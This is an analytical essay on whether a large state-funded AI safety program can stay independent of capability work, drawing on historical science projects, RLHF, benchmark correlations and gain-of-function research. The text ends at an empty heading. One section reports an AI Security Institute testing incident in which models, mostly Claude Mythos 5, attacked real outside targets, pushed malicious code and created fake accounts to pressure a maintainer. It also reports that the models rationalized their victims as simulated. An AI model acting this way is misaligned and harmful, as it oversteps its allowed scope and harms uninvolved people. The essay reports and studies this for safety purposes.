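# Can a large centralized safety research program stay independent of capability development?

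## What independence means and which programs can test it

A centralized safety research program is a single large organization, funded mostly by governments, that studies how a technology can cause harm and how to prevent it. No government has yet built one for artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of the big state science projects of the twentieth century. Several people have proposed it, and they tend to cite the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs, as the example to follow. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes that the US government spend several billion dollars training very large AI models of its own, so that officials learn what such models can do years before companies find them worth building. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) repeats a call, first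 made at a policy summit in Ottawa, for a response to AI risk on the Manhattan Project's scale.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed the same model for capability development rather than safety. It recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across all kinds of mental work. A safety program of that size would depend on governments that want to win this race and on companies that sell the technology. It is unclear whether the program could keep to safety under those conditions, and the question is now a practical one because governments have started to spend.

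In October 2026 the British government announced an AI package whose aims included scaling up home-grown AI firms and keeping the country safe from threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The safety part included £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). American spending leans further toward making AI useful. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up research with AI across 278 projects (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026), but overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).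 The National Science Foundation lists US global leadership and economic competitiveness as aims of its AI funding (NSF, *Super Intelligence*).

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure would also affect any safety program that these countries' governments funded.

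Safety research is work whose purpose is to understand, prevent or limit harm from a technology. Capability development is work whose purpose is to make a technology more powerful or more useful. Because both definitions depend on purpose, the same experiment can count as safety research in one laboratory and capability development in another. A safety mandate is a formal duty to do safety work, which a law, a charter or a budget may impose. Independence is the power to choose research, publish findings and object without needing the consent of those who build or promote the technology, and a body with a safety mandate may lack it entirely.

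A program can lose its independence in more than one way. In mission drift, an organization's work gradually moves away from its founding purpose. In capture, a public body comes under the effective control of those it is meant to check. A dual mandate requires one body to both promote and police a technology, so the conflict exists from the start.

### Five things an outsider can check

Research bodies commonly call themselves independent. That claim is easier to test in five parts: who controls the agenda, the money, access to the technology, the publications and the appointments.

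A program has lost control of its agenda when its staff cannot start a study that a sponsor would rather not see, or can study a risk only in the form that suits the sponsor's products. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is a mild example because it helped choose the topics of research it supports. In October 2026 it committed $250 million over five years to British AI safety research. The work covers secure AI agents, the security of open models and ways to reduce threats, and it uses two of Nvidia's own software products (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). These are all real safety topics, and most of the support goes to the wider research community.

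A safety program's independence depends on the form of its funding as well as the amount. Nvidia pledged an in-kind contribution (support other than cash) of compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models. The compute would come from Nvidia's cloud partners and run on Nvidia chips, and nobody had signed a contract for any of it when the pledge was announced. A laboratory director can move cash to another supplier or use it to hire a critic, but can spend compute credits only where the donor allows. A budget that would collapse if a single interested party withdrew its support is a warning sign. One defense is to spread the funding among many backers, as the AI Security Institute has tried to do with its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud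 business, as well as the Canadian and Australian governments and several philanthropies.

Access is harder to get from many sources. Safety researchers need model access, which is permission to test or study a developer's model, including versions the public never sees. They need it most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which only a few companies have. A company can refuse access, delay it, or offer only the public version, which leaves researchers unable to check what it says about the other versions. The new British biosecurity lab will receive money and access together. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access to the government's £100 million. If the companies give the full amount, two thirds of the lab's stated resources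 will come from two of the developers whose technology it has to understand.

A program has lost control of publication when a sponsor or developer can withhold or soften a finding before anyone outside reads it. Some secrecy is legitimate, since a paper on how a model helps make a pathogen is itself a hazard. Independence depends on who decides what to withhold, and on whether the researchers can at least say publicly that they disagree. The AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry, but its directors publicly addressed the government in November 2026, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). An open letter is a good sign, but publishing an unwelcome result about a named company's model is a stronger test.

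Appointments are the part most exposed to politics. A government that dislikes a safety body can install a loyal director or leave the post empty instead of abolishing it. Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the American counterpart of the British institute had no leader and was moving closer to the White House. Five months earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Such a statute secures a safety mandate and makes the center harder to close, but does much less about who runs it. A body's independence also depends on where it sits in government. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three later bills and found that all of them would put a new AI regulator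 in the Commerce Department, whose main business is promoting American industry.

A program can be independent on some of these counts and not on others, so a single verdict of "independent" or "captured" is usually incomplete. More independence is also not always better, because researchers far removed from the developers may not know which questions are urgent and may test last year's model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that government will need to work with the private sector on rigorous testing for national security threats. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that companies, in turn, may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing their models. The aim is therefore a working relationship in which neither side can veto the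 other's findings, which is harder to design than complete separation.

### Four large state programs

The Manhattan Project grew out of a small committee on uranium in 1939, and the US Army took it over in 1942. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, puts the final cost at about $2 billion, five times the first serious estimate, and peak employment at around 125,000 people. Doctors and physicists in the project's medical and health units worked on radiation protection under the same command that set the bomb's schedule.

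Apollo ran from 1961, when President Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing, to the last landing in 1972. NASA, the civilian space agency, managed it in public view. NASA's own engineers and managers were responsible for safety. After a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, Congress added an outside panel that could only advise.

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. Its main American sponsors were the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, and it had partners abroad. It had a reserved budget (a share of a larger program's money set aside for one purpose) for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics, but no safety office in the engineering sense.

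Fusion research tries to produce energy by joining light atoms. Its largest project is ITER, a reactor under construction in southern France. Seven members, including the European Union, the United States and China, signed its founding agreement in 2006. ITER has its own safety staff, who also answer to an outside authority, the French nuclear regulator, which licenses the site.

The table's annual spending figures for each program come from *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020). For the two oldest programs, the paper calculates spending by applying their peak share of US economic output, about 0.4 percent, to the 2020 economy.

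| Program | Years | Main sponsor | Spending per year, in 2020 terms | Where safety sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army | About $80 billion at peak | Medical and health units inside the project |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | NASA | About $80 billion at peak | NASA's own staff; outside advisory panel after the 1967 fire |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | US health and energy agencies | About $400 million | Reserved budget for research on ethics, law and society |
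| Fusion (ITER) | 2006 to the present | Seven members | Just under $2 billion, as planned | Own safety staff, under the French nuclear regulator |

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money depend heavily on the method. The Foundation for American Innovation puts the whole project at $24 billion, less than a third of what Levin and Maas give for one peak year. The first figure adjusts for inflation, while the second is based on an equivalent share of today's much larger economy. Anyone who proposes a safety effort "on the scale of the Manhattan Project" could mean either. The £120 million for the British institute is tiny by both measures.

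Levin and Maas also observe that the cheaper programs lacked the geopolitical urgency of the atomic bomb and the moon landing. Governments spent at the highest rate when they expected a strategic advantage. A safety program seeking funding on that scale would probably have to offer a similar reason, which would involve it in its sponsor's rivalries.

### How far the comparison carries

All four were capability programs with a safety duty inside or beside them, and their managers judged success by the bomb, the landing, the sequence or the reactor. Their histories can show how a safety unit fares next to a much larger effort to build something, but they are poor evidence about an organization whose only product is safety research. The distinction matters because some current plans follow the same pattern. Chessen and Martell, who prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model, list seven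 tasks for a national AGI program. Safety and security research is the fourth, and they justify it partly by arguing that avoiding accidents will maintain public trust and help adoption.

Two other fields are closer comparisons. Nuclear regulators fund their own research to check the safety of reactors that others design and sell. From the late 1950s, governments also paid seismologists to learn how to detect underground nuclear tests, so that compliance with a treaty against testing could be checked. Both fields produced knowledge about a technology that others controlled, as an AI safety program would. Because both faced pressure (in the United States, the military that tested the bombs also funded much of the detection research), they are better tests of independence than a quiet university department would be.

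Even so, these few cases are not a random sample, because people remember the projects that worked. Wellerstein found that calls for "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and multiplied after it, while few people invoke the War on Cancer, which looks like a failure because cancer still kills so many. Levin and Maas recall a forgotten AI example, the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US military's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI. We also can't rerun history to separate one cause from another. If a safety office failed under a deadline, the cause may have been the deadline, a weak director or the war.

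A few cases can rule out general claims about independence. If one well-documented safety office had a formal mandate and was still overruled, then a mandate is not enough. A single case of a protection holding under real pressure likewise shows that it can hold. But we can't estimate from such cases, however many we collect, how likely the next program is to stay independent.

Another difficulty with the nuclear cases is that many specialists doubt that AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that matter. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the comparison has become the dominant one in public debate, so much so that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks it is misdirecting policy, but grants that it highlights the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether that is the president deciding on the use of nuclear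 weapons or the head of a company deciding when to release an AI model.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz gave three reasons against comparing AI to nuclear technology. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, while the most important use of nuclear fission was a weapon. Second, AI doesn't depend on a scarce material that a group of states can withhold, like plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them. Third, a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees.

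The argument is against trying to control AI's spread by treaty and inspection, and most of it doesn't bear on independence. A safety officer who reports to the manager with the deadline is in the same position whether the product is a warhead, a rocket or a model. But two of the three reasons do bear on independence, and both make the AI case harder. Safety findings about a general-purpose technology have more commercial and military uses, so more people have a reason to steer the program's work toward their own goals. And because AI's value rises by degrees, it has no equivalent of the first test or the first landing, after which the pressure might ease.

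Ownership is another difference. The American government owned the Manhattan Project's work, even where private contractors did it. The Genesis Mission relies on technology companies, and an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post called the state a "mere tenant" in it. The Manhattan Project's health units may have lacked authority, but no outside company could lock them out of the plant, so the project is a misleadingly easy case for studying access.

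The broadest defense of the comparison comes from Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that most uses of the analogy do not need the two technologies to be alike. People use it to supply concepts, to make bold proposals discussable, and to identify what will fail, and the differences between the technologies often help with this last use. She also reports two cautions from the historians in the sample, that there is only one nuclear age to study and that its records may be biased. She adds her own caution that AI is changing so fast that the most relevant period of nuclear history may shift before researchers have finished studying the last one.

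## How safety research can advance capability

A safety program could drift toward capability development even with honest managers, patient sponsors and a clear mandate, because much of the knowledge that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. Such research is called dual-use because its results can be used for protection but also for harm or competitive advantage. Safety and capability research overlap in three ways: a method for controlling models can make them more useful, a test for a dangerous ability has to draw that ability out, and an AI system that can do safety research can usually do capability research as well.

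### A safety method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's judgments of its behavior. It suits goals that are easy to recognize but hard to write as a formula. In an early version, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some new behaviors. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, were looking for a form of human oversight that required little human effort, and they also found a way to train machines on tasks that nobody could previously specify.

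OpenAI's alignment team, whose job was to make models act as people intend, later applied the method to GPT-3, the company's large language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following an instruction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three steps. They first hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the scores translate into a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

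P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that a person is equally likely to prefer either answer, and a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring one. In the last step, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers with higher scores.

The contractors preferred the answers of a version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. The method made the small model better at doing what people asked, though it did not teach it more facts than the large one knew. That improvement is worth a great deal to a company selling access to a model.

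InstructGPT was also safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should have used only the text provided, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. An auditor comparing the team's results with its mission statement would have found no mission drift, because the team did the safety work it had set out to do, even though the same experiment also produced a better product.

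RLHF also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They removed most of this loss by mixing some of the original training back in. This was sensible, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety method that sacrifices little performance, but it also made RLHF more attractive commercially. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off much of the commercial race that safety researchers now worry about.

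It is harder to say how much of that race RLHF caused. Other groups were already training models to follow instructions, without a safety purpose, and the InstructGPT paper compared its model with two of these efforts. The contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT, so the safety team was ahead, but someone else might have caught up within a year or two. It would be fair to hold the team responsible only for how much sooner the product arrived because of its work.

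### Tests that draw out a dangerous ability

To find out what a model could do for a criminal, testers need it to try to help, with good tools and without its usual restraints. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore ran its cybersecurity tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some of their safety filters.

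In July 2026 the institute tested several models on a common type of challenge, retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, a model had acted on the live internet against real people and organizations unconnected to the test. Most of these runs involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such cases in 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute contained the incident about an hour after discovering it, and no real-world harm resulted.

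The incident shows that drawing out a dangerous ability is dangerous, even when it is done by a government body with no product to sell. It is weaker evidence that testing advances capability, because the institute was measuring what Mythos 5 could already do. But test materials can advance capability. A good test consists of a realistic task, a set of tools and an automatic way to score success, and a developer needs the same three things to train a model by reinforcement learning. Testers also learn which prompts and tools get the best performance out of a model, which is useful to anyone who sells AI agents. As a safety program gets better at measuring hacking ability, its test suite becomes more useful for improving that ability.

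Making the tests less realistic would make them less dangerous but also less informative. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the start of October, with tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of each run (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. A model that performs poorly in a closed network might do better outside it, so the institute now has to judge how much its results understate the threat.

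The permissive test, however, revealed behavior that a milder one might have missed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the scenario in simulation for the institute and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. A test designed to measure hacking skill therefore led to findings about whether models respect limits, which is what a safety program should study.

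### Automating the researchers

Safety and capability research overlap most when AI systems do the work. A safety researcher who wants to know how a model represents a lie will read earlier work, write code, train or probe a model, examine the results and plan the next experiment. A capability researcher looking for a cheaper way to train models does much the same with similar software. A system that can do one job without supervision could probably do most of the other, so its effect on safety depends largely on who decides what it works on and how much compute each project gets.

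Benton (2026) wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the leading companies are racing to build systems that improve themselves, and that if they succeed, progress may go from "merely fast to uncontrollable". A safety program that built an excellent automated researcher would have much of what those companies want. It could keep the system to itself, but its sponsors would know the system existed and could ask for it.

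The same problem would arise inside a government project. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) considered a scenario in which the US government races to develop advanced AI. They thought such a project should decide early, among other things, which safety research to have ready for AI systems to take over once they were able. This preparation matters because capability research is easier to automate. Its results are often easy to score, for example by how well a model predicts text or how many problems it solves, and a machine can run thousands of attempts against a score. Many safety questions have no such score. For example, nobody can yet easily check whether a model that behaves well in testing would also behave well when it has a chance to cause harm. Unless people prepare safety problems in a form that machines can work on, the machines will make faster progress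 on capability.

There is still a reasonable case for automating safety research. The field has few experienced people, and if capability research speeds up regardless, safety research done at human speed will fall further behind. This argument is strongest for a program that uses automated researchers others have already built, because such a program adds little to their capability. The argument also assumes that people can trust the results. Järviniemi and colleagues warned that models which give invalid justifications for their actions could be harder to monitor, and a safety program would have to check its automated researchers for the same faults it uses them to study.

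### Benchmarks that rise with capability

These examples show that safety and capability can overlap, but not how often. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to report progress. They asked whether more capable models also score better on safety tests.

They began with a table B of scores for 26 chat models on a set of ordinary benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Calling that combination PC₁, the capability score of model i is

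capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models. The researchers set up every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. For each benchmark, they then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' safety scores and their capability scores. This correlation compares how the two scores rank the models. It is 100 percent when the order is the same on both and −100 percent when the order is reversed.

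| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used to study oversight of strong models | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
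| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so the first four tests in the table were at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. The researchers called the resulting risk "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

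Suppose a ministry running a large public safety program pays a laboratory by its results on TruthfulQA. In Ren and colleagues' data, scores on that test had an 83.1 percent correlation with the compute used to train the model, so the laboratory could meet its target by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also described how people tend to count whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and how applicants describe capability work as safety work when grants are available for safety. A program with "safety" in its name and a large grant budget would encourage both habits.

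The study's correlations across different models do not show that a particular safety method improves capability. InstructGPT roughly doubled GPT-3's rate of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA without any increase in size, but the correlations do not measure how much of that gain was in safety. A low correlation also does not prove that a test measures anything important. The strongest models in the sample, such as Llama-3 70B, are far behind those of 2026.

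Ren and colleagues had noticed that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability while scores on two tests of how models tend to behave fell, and they warned against relying on this distinction without measuring it. The 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 found a similar gap within one much stronger model, which could write that an attack would hurt someone and then carry it out. Greater capability seems to have given models a better understanding of what people want without reliably making them act on it. A safety program that measures behavior directly is therefore less likely to end up funding general capability than one that tests what models know.

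### An illustration of timing

Even a safety project that advances capability can be worth doing if it advances safety more. Ren and colleagues call this differential progress. A simple model, offered here only as an illustration, puts it in terms of dates:

margin = date of dangerous capability − date of adequate safety

A positive margin means that adequate safety arrives first. If a project brings safety forward by a months and dangerous capability forward by b months, then

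new margin = old margin + a − b

The project helps only if it speeds up safety more than capability. Suppose that without it, dangerous capability would arrive in January 2030 and adequate safety in July 2030, leaving six months of danger. If the project brings safety forward by six months and capability by two, capability arrives in November 2029 and safety in January 2030, which shortens the dangerous period to two months. If it instead brings safety forward by two months and capability by six, capability arrives in July 2029 and safety in May 2030, which lengthens the dangerous period to ten months. In either case the project could truthfully report that it had made AI safer sooner, so such a report doesn't show that it helped.

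The model leaves out that safety and danger both arrive gradually, and that nobody knows a or b in advance. The value of b should count only the time gained over what other researchers would have done anyway, so the rival work on instruction following matters in judging InstructGPT. The model also assumes that developers adopt a safety method as soon as it exists. It treats all other preparation as fixed, although a two-month advance in capability also gives legislators, hospitals and everyone else two months less to prepare. It also ignores that a and b may depend on each other, because some safety problems become easier to study once a stronger model exists. People who want safety research close to frontier development rely on that last point, while their critics tend to think that b is larger than the companies admit.

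### Public money and a more transmissible virus

Biologists faced this problem earlier, in publicly funded research meant to protect people. The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. Scientists wanted to know whether it could gain that ability. In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people.

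The teams had a sound but incomplete defensive argument. Health officials who knew which genetic changes made the virus more transmissible could watch for them in wild birds and start preparing vaccines. Critics replied that the work had created the danger it was meant to warn about, and that an accident or a published method could release it. In December 2011 a federal advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments the next month. The board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

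The viruses already existed when the board looked at the work. Since then, the US government has tried to make the decision earlier, but it has reversed its policy many times. In 2014 it stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and two related groups of dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or transmissible. It lifted the pause in 2017 and required the health department to review such proposals before funding them. The department later approved further work by both laboratories. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025, just before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they missed the September deadline.

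A protective purpose and public funding did not prevent the flu research program from producing the hazard it was studying, and review at the proposal stage gave officials a choice that they no longer had in 2011. The comparison with AI is limited, though, because the flu scientists' incentives were mostly academic and a more transmissible flu had no market. An AI safety program would make discoveries that some of the richest companies in the world want to use, so it would face more pressure than the virologists did.

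### Inside or outside the frontier laboratories

If safety research needs the most advanced models, a program that stays away from capability work may have little to study. Anthropic has argued since its early years that some serious problems appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need to work on them at the frontier. Recent events give this argument some support. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' best internal models can be safely released. Outsiders could not have raised this concern, because the public has never seen these models.

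Companies can also search records that outsiders don't have. After Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems during tests run by an evaluation partner, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An independent program would need the company's permission and a great deal of compute to do the same.

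The best reply is that a researcher inside a company can see the danger and still have no power to act on it. Faisal (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*, described an open letter by Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's internal research infrastructure team. In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic believes it must have the most capable models because it is the only company that will take the right precautions. He argued that this belief has sped up the race and made it harder for companies to cooperate. This is one former employee's description of his colleagues' thinking, but the reasoning he criticizes is familiar. If being safe requires being first, every capability project becomes a safety project, and a safety mandate loses the distinction it depends on.

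In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that safety work inside the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of getting the next model ready to ship. He also wrote that people come to believe whatever lets them keep doing work they love, and admitted that he had done so himself for years. He offered LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal, as an alternative. It has no shareholders, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

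Bengio conceded the main objection to his position, that people inside the companies have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. If those most worried about the risks resign, the companies will keep building with fewer people who object. Some employees have objected without leaving. When the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September with a public warning, key staff who were still there endorsed the warning, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). But Coxon also described colleagues who thought the race was unstoppable and only tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible, and such people may change very little despite how much they know.

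Moving safety research out of a company does not remove its overlap with capability research either. LawZero plans to build AI that is safe by design, and if it succeeds, that AI will presumably also be useful. Its researchers would then face the same question OpenAI's alignment team faced in 2022, but without shareholders pressing for a particular answer.

Benton chose a position between the two when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. Such outsiders depend on developers for access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had, for the first time, released a model without giving it to the British testers. When outsiders do have access, though, their review can improve on what a company finds alone. Anthropic's first search of its records, covering roughly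 141,000 transcripts, found three break-ins. It discovered a fourth only in August, after collecting material to share with METR led it to notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts.

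## The Manhattan Project after its original reason had gone

The physicists who pressed the US government to build an atomic bomb wanted protection from a German one. German chemists had discovered at the end of 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to a new kind of bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when Hitler came to power, drafted the letter. Many of the scientists who later joined the project were also refugees who believed Hitler would use such a weapon if his scientists built it first. Their work was capability development done for protection, and that reason lapsed about nine months before the United States dropped the first bomb.

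### From the German threat to Hiroshima

Roosevelt approved a major research effort in October 1941. General Leslie Groves took charge for the Army in September 1942 and secured the top priority rating for scarce wartime materials. *“Always” the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) recounts that his project at times used more of these top ratings than all other programs combined. Fear of a German bomb made the project so urgent.

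In late 1944 an American intelligence mission code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies into Europe, learned that the German program had made almost no progress. The United States nevertheless sped up its own work that December so that it could use the bombs during the war, according to Makhijani (2025) in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*. On March 27, 1945, Groves and the under secretary of war agreed that Germany's coming defeat would "remove the race element" but not "the necessity for going ahead", according to Groves's record of the conversation, which Byers (2002) quotes in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*. Germany surrendered on May 8. The project tested a bomb in New Mexico on July 16, and American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on August 6 and Nagasaki on August 9.

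Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, is known for leaving when the German threat disappeared. His doubts had begun in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat was recalling this four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, and did not vouch for the exact words. When he asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file that portrayed him as a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 started a public argument, but Rotblat's could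 not start one even inside the laboratory because he had to hide his reasons.

### What kept the work going

By 1945 the project consisted mostly of factories. According to Wellerstein, about 80 percent of the project's $2 billion ($1.6 billion) went to Hanford in Washington State and Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which made plutonium and enriched uranium for the bombs. About 4 percent ($80 million) went to the laboratory at Los Alamos. Large companies such as DuPont ran the plants, which would keep producing material until somebody ordered them to stop.

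The scientists with the most doubts worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had solved most of its main problems by then. They had time to think about the consequences of the bomb, but the project needed little more work from them. So if they had all resigned in June 1945, the plants would probably still have delivered the material for the bombs on schedule.

The money also gave officials a personal reason to want the bomb used. The project had taken resources from the rest of the war effort, and members of Congress were demanding to know why. One of them was Senator Harry Truman, whom the War Department turned away in 1944. Jack Madigan, a department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate a success, but that after a failure "they won't investigate anything else". James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilization office, warned Roosevelt in March 1945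 that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Groves said in his March conversation that flinching from use would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of all who had authorized the work. The $2 billion was a sunk cost that no decision about Japan could recover, but the officials' reputations still depended on what happened next.

Secrecy kept most people from asking whether the original reason still held. Groves allowed each worker to know only what the job required, so many did not know they were making a bomb. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, had arranged for the project to bypass the usual congressional appropriations committees. Fewer than a dozen people dealt with wartime policy on the bomb. At Chicago the Army ordered scientists to discuss such matters only in twos and threes. They got around the order by booking a small room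 with a large anteroom, where people "waiting" for the meeting could talk. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the project despite the secrecy.

The Soviet Union had also begun to replace Germany as the enemy. In the spring of 1945, Szilard went to see Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, to argue for international control of nuclear energy. Byrnes thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians more manageable. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, concluded that the main aim was to end the war quickly and that impressing the Soviets was secondary. But he thought the secondary aim discouraged officials from looking for alternatives to using the bomb, because its use seemed to promise advantages after the war as well.

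The scientists had their own reasons to continue. Rotblat most often heard that they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said near the end of his life that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

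Technical work also shaped decisions that looked political. Officials in Washington had first discussed a military target. Malloy's *'The Rules of Civilized Warfare'* traces the assumption that the bomb would fall on cities to Los Alamos in 1943 and 1944, where it arose largely from concerns about how to deliver the weapon and make it work.

### What became of the objections

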